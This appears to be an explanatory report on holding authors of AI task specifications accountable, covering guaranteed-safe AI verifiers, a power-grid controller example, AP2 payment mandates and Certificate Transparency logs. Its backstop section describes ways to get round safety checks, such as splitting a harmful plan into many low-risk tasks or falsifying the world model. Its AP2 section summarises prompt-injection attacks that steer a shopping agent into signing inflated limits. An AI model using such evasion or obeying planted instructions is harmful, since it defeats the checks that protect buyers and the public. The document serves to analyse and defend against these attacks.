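# Attribution, audit logs and liability for authors of AI task specifications

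## Task specifications, their authors and the case for accountability

A task specification is a statement of what an AI system should achieve and within what limits. It may be a paragraph of plain English typed into a chat window or several hundred lines of formal logic. The specification author is the person or organisation that writes or approves it. As AI systems get better at following specifications, more of the danger of using them comes from the specifications themselves, because a system that follows instructions faithfully will also follow careless and malicious ones.

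Prevention stops a harmful task before it does damage. The system may refuse the task, the author may be denied access to the system, or enforced bounds may cut the task short. Accountability applies after the damage is done. Investigators trace the harm to whoever tasked the system, and a court then punishes that person or makes them pay compensation. Advocates of accountability want authors to sign their specifications. They also want a tamper-evident log, in which later deletions or alterations can be detected, though not always prevented. This approach is attractive because it hinders honest authors very little. It is much less clear whether it is adequate when a single task might cause a catastrophe.

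### Guaranteed-safe AI

Research on AI with mathematical guarantees separates the system from its instructions most sharply. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses both to try to show that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification. If it succeeds, it issues a proof certificate that other people can check, usually with far less effort than it took to find the proof.

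Let M be the world model, C the controller that an AI system has produced and φ the specification. The strongest certificate shows that C satisfies φ in every case that M allows. A weaker one puts an upper bound on the probability that C violates φ. Where neither is attainable, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound, provided the estimate converges as computing time grows. They want these guarantees because testing cannot provide them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day.

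All of this is relative to M and φ, and the world model M may be wrong. Under the framework, if the model errs with probability at most ε in any one step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a property proven over n steps holds in the real world. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps in a day, so if ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound falls to about 87 per cent by the end of it.

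The risk of a bad specification is harder to quantify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, which hedges against an honest author's mistake but does little against an author who intends harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, separates validation (are the specified properties desirable?) from verification (does the system have them?), and a proof certificate addresses only verification.

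Plain-language requests add a further gap, because a person or, increasingly, another AI model has to translate them into φ. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on a single benchmark language models got the meaning right in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of their translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Most of the translations were syntactically valid, so a verifier would accept them and certify compliance with something the author never meant. The review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating, but the finding still complicates the idea of an answerable author, who may have approved a formal text without being able to read it.

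### A grid controller with two bad authors

Dalrymple and colleagues single out critical infrastructure, including power grids, as an application worth pursuing. Suppose a town needs 240 megawatts. Two equal lines bring in cheap power, each able to carry 100 megawatts without overheating, and a local plant can supply the rest at higher cost. An AI system designs the controller that decides, minute by minute, how much power to draw from each source. A sound specification requires the controller to meet demand, hold frequency and voltage within their bands, keep each line at or below 100 megawatts, and do all this at the lowest cost. The controller imports 200 megawatts and has the local plant generate 40.

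A negligent author leaves out the limit on line load. The world model describes how power divides between the lines but not how they heat up, because its builders assumed that the specification would limit the load. The cheapest plan is now to import all 240 megawatts, 120 on each line. The verifier confirms that the plan meets demand within the frequency and voltage bands, and its certificate is correct. On the real grid, the first line to overheat sags and disconnects, the whole load shifts to the other, and the town loses power. Nothing has malfunctioned, but if the world model had included heating, the verifier would have found that the plan fails to meet demand and would have withheld the certificate. The omission causes the blackout because neither the specification nor the model accounts for overheating.

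A malicious author explicitly asks the AI to cause the blackout by disconnecting both lines and stopping the plant at six o'clock on a January evening, and to keep the town without power for as long as possible. Verification then helps the attacker, because the certificate gives assurance that the attack will succeed against every countermeasure the world model covers.

A cleverer attacker would submit a specification identical to the negligent author's, so nobody could tell from the text alone which of them wrote it. The two differ in what they knew and wanted, and the evidence for that is in drafts, messages, ignored warnings and payments, if anyone kept records of them.

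### What a generic backstop catches

A generic backstop is a safety property imposed on every task, whatever its author asks for. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools for this kind of verification, and its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives an example of the form such a property could take: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. One way to write it is

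P(H | plan) − P(H | no action) ≤ δ

where H is the harm, here a loss of supply to the town, and δ is a small number. The comparison with inaction is there for a reason. Grid operators sometimes cut off one district deliberately to save the rest, and a flat ban on disconnections would forbid the rescue. Under the comparative rule the rescue passes, because doing nothing would be worse.

The open request for a blackout fails this test because H is nearly certain with the plan and unlikely without it. The negligent author's plan is harder to catch. If the backstop uses the same world model, which leaves out heating, it computes the same risk with or without the plan and lets the plan through. It catches the omission only if it has its own, fuller model, preferably one built by other people. For honest mistakes, the independence of the model therefore matters more than the wording of the rule.

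An attacker who knows the rule can get around it in several ways. If δ is one in a thousand, a hundred separate tasks can each pass and together carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. The attacker can also choose a harm outside the definition of H, such as running transformers hot so that they fail years early, or falsify the model by entering a line rating of 150 when the true figure is 100. Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, has described an attack of this last type on his own proposed architecture. The design relies on a world model that assumes little about human behaviour. Somebody could replace that part with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, and the resulting policy would probably include attempts to persuade people, even though the case for approval had been purely descriptive.

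Backstops that apply to single actions also have a practical weakness. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. Blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, in a narrow domain.

A backstop also doesn't bind anyone who can use a system without it. In its original 2024 thesis, ARIA aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which would have been the natural place for a universal backstop. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient. An attacker can therefore look for a system with weaker limits, which is one of the better reasons to want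 a way to hold authors accountable as well.

### The author as the threat

The AI alignment literature covers malicious authors under the "bad principal problem", a term from *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023). The paper defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended, and the principal as the actor with whom the system is aligned. If the principal wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes matters worse, because the system becomes more useful to the principal and less likely to backfire. The paper's example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. The principal in the paper is mostly the developer. A user who tries to get bomb-making advice from a public chatbot is not a principal, since a chatbot aligned with its developer would refuse. But where a system's whole job is to satisfy a specification,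 whoever wrote the specification takes the principal's place.

Guest and colleagues focus mostly on measures taken before misuse occurs. Governments could license the development of powerful systems and control access to large computing clusters. Developers could guard the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), because anyone who holds them can strip out most safeguards for a few hundred dollars. For during and after misuse, they mention hardening society against attack, and detecting and punishing offenders through the criminal justice system, which "might disincentivize" others. They write little else about punishment, referring readers elsewhere for details and saying that such measures apply to misuse in general. They do not estimate how many principals the threat of punishment would deter.

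davidad holds that misuse needs solving sooner than accidents do, because catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology. On the formal requirements themselves his view is that they should be "understood, reviewed, discussed, and signed-off on by multiple humans", with automated adversaries searching them for holes. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that he proofread, describe software for the purpose: a version-control system for the world model that tracks every edit, stores each stakeholder's approval or disapproval and logs the discussion. Most of the requirements in that plan are prohibitions, such as not raising anybody's probability of dying, which are easier for a group to review than a full statement of what people value.

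Sign-off by several people serves partly to prevent flawed or malicious specifications. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking the missing line limit. Three reviewers who work independently will all overlook it in 2.7 per cent of cases. If they rely on the same template or AI assistant, they will tend to miss it together, and the figure rises towards 30 per cent. A malicious author must also deceive or recruit the reviewers. The stored approvals help with accountability by giving an investigator a list of people to question. They can also weaken it, because each of ten signatories can claim to have relied on the other nine.

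ARIA's thesis makes the strongest case for concentrating on this stage. AI systems do the laborious search for proofs and a small, trusted program checks the result, so nobody needs to read the proof. As the method scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit. She considers the institutions that would keep such work accountable an open problem. Another is giving people who did not carry out the verification good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in front of them.

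### Signatures, attribution and degrees of fault

Cryptographic hashing is a standard answer to at least part of that problem. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the value unpredictably, and for a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a value. The town's engineers can therefore hash the specification they hold and compare the result with the hash recorded in the certificate. If the two match, the verifier checked the same text the engineers hold, whether or not it includes the line limit. Log designers also link hashes into chains or trees, so that a change to one entry shows up elsewhere in the log.

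A hash does not reveal who wrote a file, so the author also needs a digital signature, which relies on a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Software hashes the document and uses the secret key to compute a signature on the hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the secret key was used to sign exactly this text. The signature identifies the key, but not necessarily the person responsible for the text. A thief may have used the key, or an employee acting on somebody else's orders, or its owner may have registered it under a false name.

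The signature also covers only the text, while a victim starts from the harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability in a way that suits this situation, as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. The path links the action to the agent and the agent to the person or company behind it, and the architecture must make each link independently verifiable. Both links are needed because monitoring an agent closely does not by itself identify a defendant.

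At present, the link between an agent's harmful behaviour and its operator is often missing. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees the behaviour but not the account that paid for the underlying model, while the company hosting the model sees the account but not what the agent did in the outside world. This holds whether the operator was careless or hostile. They concede that ordinary investigation can connect the two in a single case, but argue that the number of cases makes this difficult. They propose planting a distinctive signal in material the agent will read and having the company search its logs for it. This works only for models that a vendor hosts, which excludes operators who run models on private hardware.

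The outcome of a case against an author depends largely on the author's state of mind. Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, where the failure causes harm. An economic version of the test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If a £5,000 review would have removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £50 million blackout, it would have saved £50,000 in expectation, so skipping it was negligent. Recklessness requires that the author knew of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead anyway, for example by approving a file after a colleague wrote that the line limit was missing. Under strict liability, the author pays for the harm whatever their state of mind, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The victim need only show that the activity falls under the rule and caused the loss.

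These liability standards require different records. For strict liability, it may be enough to know who approved the specification. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor needs to know what the author had read beforehand, which a signature on the final text does not show. In common-law countries, a prosecutor must also prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant must usually show only that it is more likely than not, so evidence that is sufficient for damages can be insufficient for a conviction.

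### When the threat of punishment deters

Compensation helps victims afterwards. For accountability to stand in for prevention, it has to change what authors do beforehand. The simplest condition comes from the economics of crime. A rational wrongdoer holds back when

p × S > G

where p is the probability of being caught and punished, S is the sanction and G is the gain from the act, all as the wrongdoer sees them. An attacker who stands to make £1 million from a blackout, and who puts the chance of punishment at one in twenty, holds back only if the sanction is worth more than £20 million to them. For the negligent author G is the £5,000 saved by skipping the review, and p is the added chance of liability that comes with skipping it. A modest threat will usually do.

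The inequality leaves out the harm to the public. A law that deters 999 of every 1,000 would-be offenders works very well against shoplifting, because the remaining one steals little. If the offence is disabling a national grid, the remaining one may do more damage than all 999 deterred thefts would have. Raising S in proportion to the harm solves this only if the larger sanction can still reach the author and still matters to them.

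Four requirements lie behind the condition. The author must be identifiable, must be within reach, must have something to lose, and must weigh consequences.

The value of p is the fraction of cases in which investigators identify the right author, multiplied by the fraction of those authors they can bring before a court. If these fractions are one half and one fifth, p is one in ten. Better signatures and logs raise the first fraction but not the second. For example, an author who works for a foreign government may be identified and still be beyond the court's reach.

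S cannot exceed what the author has to lose. A prison sentence cannot exceed a lifetime, and a company with £2 million in assets faces the same financial threat whether it causes £2 million of damage or £2 billion. Lawyers call this financial limit the judgment-proof problem.

The last requirement concerns the author's own reasoning. Someone who forgets the line limit isn't weighing the consequences at that moment, so the threat of punishment has to work earlier, when the author or an employer decides whether to pay for a review. Attackers may misjudge p, and its true value makes no difference to those who think they are too clever to be caught. An author who expects to die in the attack, or who wants the world to know who did it, may not see punishment as a loss.

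## Signed purchase instructions in the Agent Payments Protocol

Card payments meet these requirements better than most activities because banks know who their customers are and merchants have a business to lose. Payments also provide a well-developed example of a signed task specification for AI agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open set of rules for agents that spend money on somebody's behalf. Older payment systems were designed for people to click "buy" themselves. When an agent does so, the merchant cannot tell whether the customer wanted the purchase, and if the agent makes a mistake, it is unclear whether the customer, the merchant or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

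AP2 is meant to settle such questions with mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. The person who approves a mandate is the specification author, and the task is a purchase.

### Mandates in 2025 and in version 0.2

AP2's *Core Concepts*, a page from the protocol's first version, describes three kinds of mandate. A buyer who was present for the purchase signed a Cart Mandate, an exact order that the merchant had drawn up. A buyer who would be absent signed an Intent Mandate, which contained product categories, permitted payment methods, an expiry time and the agent's plain-language description of the buyer's request. The Payment Mandate showed the card network and the card's issuer that an AI agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

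The current AP2 specification, version 0.2, came out in April 2026 and defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that move the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits before the exact order is known, and a closed form, which authorises a specific order. Buyers who are present sign closed mandates directly. Buyers who won't be present sign open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones within those limits. The Payment Mandate, previously a notice, is therefore now an authorisation with its own limits.

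The published format for open mandates also drops the agent's prose account of the request. It relies on typed constraints, such as a list of permitted merchants or a maximum amount, and each type has a rule that ordinary software can evaluate. Software must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. An open mandate is thus a small formal specification that the merchant and the payment companies verify.

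### Two concert tickets while the buyer is away

One of AP2's examples is the purchase of two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Suppose someone wants to buy two tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $500.

The shopping agent first repeats back what it thinks the buyer wants, then drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate names the ticket seller, lists the identifiers of acceptable tickets and sets the quantity at two. The Payment Mandate names the payee, the card and the maximum amount. The format requires this maximum as a whole number of cents, so $500 becomes 50000. (The specification's own sample entry for the field reads 100.50, which suggests that experts can get the units wrong too.)

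The agent passes both drafts to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. It displays the mandates, the buyer approves them with a fingerprint or something similar, and the trusted surface has them signed. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which stops anyone from spending the money on an unrelated order. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last one hour. A buyer who signs on Wednesday for tickets that go on sale on Friday needs mandates that last much longer, which gives anyone who takes control of the agent more time to misuse them.

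On Friday the agent finds two tickets for $480 in total. The seller signs a record of the tickets and the price. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, puts the hash of the seller's record into each, and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks them against the buyer's limits and releases a payment token for this order. The seller checks the order against the Checkout Mandates before charging the card. If the seller cannot tell whether the order fits them, it can require the buyer to approve the purchase in person. Afterwards the seller and its payment processor each sign a receipt.

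The card network may receive the Payment Mandate, which shows the seller, the amount, the card and the hash of the order, but not the concert or the seats. This protects the buyer's privacy but prevents the network from judging a complaint about the seats until somebody supplies the Checkout Mandate.

Suppose the tickets turn out to be for seats behind a pillar, and the buyer disputes the charge. The case would turn on these documents:

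| Document | Signing key | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout and Payment Mandates | The buyer's or the agent provider's | The limits on the purchase |
| Record of the order | The seller's | The tickets and price on offer |
| Closed Checkout and Payment Mandates | The agent's | The order and payment the agent approved |
| Checkout and Payment Receipts | The seller's and the payment processor's | Whether each accepted the mandate |

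An investigator recomputes the hash of the order, confirms that both closed mandates contain it, checks that the purchase is within the buyer's limits and matches each receipt to its mandate. If these checks pass and the open mandate listed those seats as acceptable, the documents support the seller's case. The buyer's complaint is then against the agent, which translated "close to the main stage" into a poor list of tickets. AP2 has no built-in constraint type for a good view, although developers can define new types.

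The specification does not settle how long anyone must keep these documents, how a card network would obtain them or how the network should decide the case. The Checkout Mandate is the more important document in this dispute. The specification lists only the merchant and the shopping agent as parties that may be able to produce it, and either may prefer not to.

### Approval and intent

AP2's documentation describes a mandate as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls mandates "a durable record of consent". The second description is closer to what a signature can prove, because a signature only ties a text to a key.

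AP2 allows a purchase instruction to be signed with either the buyer's key or the key of the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, the buyer holds a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the second, the company signs after its application has obtained the buyer's consent, and the signature proves that the company vouches for the buyer's approval. The second arrangement is easier to set up, but the company may have an interest in a dispute over the purchase, for instance if the buyer objects to what its agent chose.

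The signature does not show whether a thief used the buyer's key, so the buyer needs other evidence of theft, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or proof that they were asleep at the time.

Approval also does not prove that the buyer understood the mandate. The trusted surface has to display it, but people may be distracted when they approve it on their phones. A missing constraint is especially hard to notice. If the agent leaves out the list of permitted payees, the screen may be only one line shorter, and a buyer who approves the mandate authorises payment to anyone, up to the maximum.

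The agent interprets the buyer's request at an even earlier step, and AP2 leaves the method to developers. The agent writes the mandate, although the buyer counts as its author. Shopping constraints are much simpler than the planning problems in the review by Dantas and colleagues, so mistranslations are presumably rarer, but a correctly signed mistranslation will pass every check. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the chain from human to purchase is as short as it could be. A longer chain would create more opportunities for misreading.

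The specification sensibly assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. It tells developers to treat every language model as a potential attacker and relies on the signed limits to contain the damage.

### Security tests and actual use

Independent researchers have found that attackers can exploit the gap between a signed mandate and the buyer's intent. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) used prompt injection to attack the workflow for buyers who are present, and pointed out that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produces the mandate. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 of the protocol more broadly in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight high-risk in at least one type of deployment.

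Aviv and colleagues had no complete public deployment to attack, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. In one scenario, a buyer asks for a camera at no more than $50 but authorises up to $80, partly because a dishonest merchant has influenced what the agent read beforehand. The attacker forges nothing, and the final charge falls within the signed limit. The ratings exclude extra defences a company might add, and the researchers propose several, including a screen that shows the exact maximum and rejects one above the buyer's limit. A test system also cannot show how often such attacks would succeed against real shoppers.

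Seven of the 48 threats concern accountability. For example, a ticket marketplace can appear in the signed records as the seller while an unnamed reseller sets the terms and supplies the tickets. An investigator can use the signatures to identify the marketplace but not the reseller.

Commercial use is at an early stage. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* reports that more than 60 companies, including American Express and PayPal, were collaborating with Google on AP2 around its launch. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, with the release of version 0.2. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop the protocol further, so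 the current version is a starting point for a standard.

AP2's published sample purchases use mock payment companies. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* records a live payment by an AI agent through Santander, announced in March 2026. That payment used Mastercard's Agent Pay rather than AP2 and took place in a controlled environment, and Mastercard said it was not a commercial rollout. AP2 also has many rivals, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Because AP2 has had so little real use, it is unclear how much weight card networks will give a mandate in a dispute between buyer and seller.

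### Why accountability suits payments

AP2 uses prevention as well as accountability. The wallet should refuse to release money for an order above $500, so accountability mainly has to deal with losses within the signed limits. The agent could still spend more than $500 by signing two orders of $480 under the same open mandate before either receipt arrives, since each order is below the maximum. Under the specification, the agent's software is not supposed to do this, and payment companies may reject the second order but don't have to.

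Even so, the loss is likely to be hundreds of dollars, and card payments are often reversible. A buyer whose tickets never arrive can ask the bank for a chargeback, which recovers the money from the merchant's bank. If the merchant is bankrupt, its bank normally bears the loss, which largely solves the judgment-proof problem. In the United States, federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Banks and merchants accepted the card networks' dispute rules before any agent made a purchase, so a victim doesn't need to find the wrongdoer and sue.

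Payment companies can also treat errors as a running cost. If one agent purchase in 500 went wrong and the average loss were $250, the cost would be 50 cents per purchase, which fees could cover. The system can work even if the threat of a chargeback doesn't deter every dishonest seller.

A buyer may be worse off with a mandate than without one. The $50 limit applies to unauthorised use, and a seller can offer the signed mandate as evidence that the buyer authorised the order, even if the agent misread the buyer's request. Whether a payment can be reversed also depends on the payment method. One sample purchase in AP2 uses x402, a standard for cryptocurrency payments, which are generally final. The buyer may then be unable to recover the money even if the documents show exactly what happened.

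Most of the conditions that make mistaken card payments easy to correct are missing when the harm is catastrophic. The grid controller's specification in the earlier example has no field that caps the damage from a blackout the way 50000 caps the price of the tickets. The death of a patient whose ventilator lost power cannot be reversed like a $480 charge. The town's residents signed nothing and have no dispute procedure with the author, and no bank has agreed to cover what the author cannot pay. Nobody can spread the cost over millions of similar blackouts either. The one condition that might still hold is an identifiable author, provided that the author signed with a key that can be traced to a real person.

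A wallet and a seller must also accept a ticket-buying agent's mandate before any money moves. A scheme called Mandato requires a similar check before an agent can call any tool. But an attacker who has already broken into the grid's controls doesn't need anyone to accept a mandate, and can give the agent an unsigned instruction.

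## Certificate Transparency: a public log that exposed wrongly issued certificates

Certificate Transparency records website certificates in public logs that anyone can read and that the operators cannot alter undetected, whereas AP2's signed records stay with the companies involved in each purchase. It is the best-tested example of a tamper-evident log whose contents have led to a wrongdoer losing its business.

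### Website certificates and the DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it must check that the server belongs to that site. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a public key. An organisation called a certification authority signs the file after checking that whoever asked for it controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate if the authority is in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that the maker of the browser or operating system maintains.

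Any authority on the list can generally sign a certificate for any domain, so a bank that buys its certificates from one careful authority is still exposed to the mistakes of all the others. In 2011 somebody hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. The signatures were genuine, so browsers that trusted DigiNotar would accept the certificates. The domains' owners had no easy way to find out, because an attacker shows a fraudulent certificate only to the people under attack. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the breach motivated Certificate Transparency.

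In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper proposed public logs of certificates that operators can add to but never delete from. Anyone may submit a certificate. The log's operator checks that it leads back to a known authority, which keeps out spam and identifies the issuer, and immediately returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Many browsers now reject certificates without evidence of logging in at least two logs, so an authority that doesn't log its certificates would struggle to sell them. Domain owners can regularly check new log entries for their own domain names. This doesn't stop an authority from signing a bad certificate, but it gives the owner a chance to notice.

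### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The logs would be of little use if an operator could delete an embarrassing entry. The simplest defence is a hash chain, in which the operator hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Changing the third entry changes c₃ and every later value. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash last week can recompute the chain today and notice the change. Mandato's record of tool calls is a chain of this kind.

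Chains become awkward when they are long. To prove that the third entry belongs to a chain of a billion, the operator has to hand over almost all of the later entries as well. Certificate logs therefore use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, d0 to d7, the tree looks like this:

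```
                     root
              /                \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
      h01       h23        h45       h67
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The hash of d0 is h0, the hash of h0 and h1 joined together is h01, and so on. (The standard puts one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

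Suppose a reader has the root, signed by the operator, and wants to know whether d2 is in the log. The operator sends the hashes h3, h01 and h4567. The reader hashes d2 to get h2, combines it with h3 to get h23, combines that with h01 to get h0123, and combines that with h4567. If the result equals the root, d2 is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different set of hashes that leads to the same root.

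Each extra hash in an inclusion proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so ten hashes are enough for 1,024 entries and thirty for about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a log of a billion certificates takes up less than a kilobyte.

A reader also needs to know that the operator has not rewritten old entries. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had six entries, and that root was the hash of h0123 and h45. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h0123, h45 and h67. The reader hashes h0123 with h45 to get the old root, then hashes h45 with h67, and h0123 with the result, to get the new one. Both roots depend on the same h0123 and h45, which cover the first six entries, so those entries have not changed. If the operator had replaced d2, h0123 would be different and the reader could not reproduce the old root. The hashes the operator sends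 are called a consistency proof, which needs at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

### Split views and independent witnesses

An operator can pass all these tests and still cheat by keeping two trees. The people under attack see a tree that contains the forged certificate, while the domain's owner sees one that does not. Neither tree ever loses an entry, so every proof is valid. Readers can expose the fraud by comparing roots, but only if someone actually compares them. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues argued that this check meant readers would not have to trust the logs blindly. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling are more cautious in the revised standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. They warn that an operator can evade the audits by showing inconsistent views, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work.

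Independent witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it countersigned. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns the new root only if the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. Readers ignore any root that has too few countersignatures.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four countersignatures. Two conflicting roots need eight countersignatures between them, and honest witnesses will sign only one of the two, so at least three witnesses must be dishonest and sign both. In general, with n witnesses and a threshold of k, a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. If readers require only three countersignatures out of five, a single dishonest witness can be enough to create a split view. But a high threshold makes the log more fragile. If readers require four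 out of five, they cannot accept any new root while two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses work entirely with hashes, so they can vouch for the history of a log whose contents they have never read.

### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

On 14 September 2015, at around 19:20 GMT, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is a signed statement that an authority intends to issue a certificate, and the logging standard treats a wrongly issued pre-certificate as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the public logs. It was an Extended Validation certificate, a type that Chrome had required authorities to log since January. Symantec had issued it during internal testing,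 it was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk.

Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google's staff found several more after searching the logs for a few minutes. After another audit, Symantec announced on 12 October a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered, bringing its total to 2,645. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the practice went back to April 2009. Quality-assurance staff could use old tools to obtain certificates without review, and the staff responsible for checking requests skipped steps for their colleagues. Symantec dismissed three employees, and Google required it to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

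The wider logging soon exposed another failure. In January 2017, in *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates*, the independent researcher Ayer (2017) reported four certificates for example.com that the domain's owner confirmed it had not authorised. He also found obvious test certificates, including two that each covered eleven domains, from test.com to test11.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners. Symantec replied that an audited partner that it had authorised to issue certificates was responsible. A Google engineer asked why the reforms Symantec had announced after the 2015 incident had not prevented a similar one.

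Questioning Symantec then revealed more than the logs had. Google reported that Symantec's answers had raised the number of affected certificates from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and maintained that only 127 were wrongly issued. The investigation also found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about their security deficiencies. A log entry identifies the authority that signed a certificate, but it doesn't record what the authority's managers knew. The browser makers had to ask them, and Symantec had a strong commercial reason to answer.

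The browser makers agreed to gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Under Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the version of Chrome due in April 2018 would reject those issued before 1 June 2016, when full logging became compulsory, and the version due that October would reject nearly all the rest. Google introduced the final step over several weeks to limit the number of websites that stopped working, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox, and Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

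The browser makers imposed this severe sanction without going to court, but about 37 months passed between the google.com pre-certificate and the final withdrawal. The last 13 months gave websites that had bought certificates in good faith time to replace them. The case is better evidence that logs help to remove a bad issuer than that they deter one. Symantec already had to log everything when its partner issued the example.com certificates, and the prospect of a public record did not stop the partner's staff.

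### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been running internal tests and somebody had entered the addresses incorrectly. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only after a post appeared on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September 2025. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, the first after 33 minutes. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, found on 3 September that the other three were still valid.

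The time it took for somebody to report a problem has varied enormously:

| Domain or address | First certificate | First public report | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google.com | 14 September 2015 | 18 September 2015 | 4 days | The domain's owner |
| example.com | 14 July 2016 | 19 January 2017 | 189 days | An outside researcher |
| 1.1.1.1 | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 561 days | A forum user |

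Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find the certificates, since it operates certificate logs and runs a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It admits that its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, that its filters could not handle the huge number of legitimate certificates issued for its own domains, and that it had not turned on alerts for all of those domains because the alerts were so noisy. Staff also misjudged two reports from outsiders on 2 and 3 September. Once the team noticed a message on a public mailing list, it acted quickly, and Fina revoked the last certificate less than 20 hours later.

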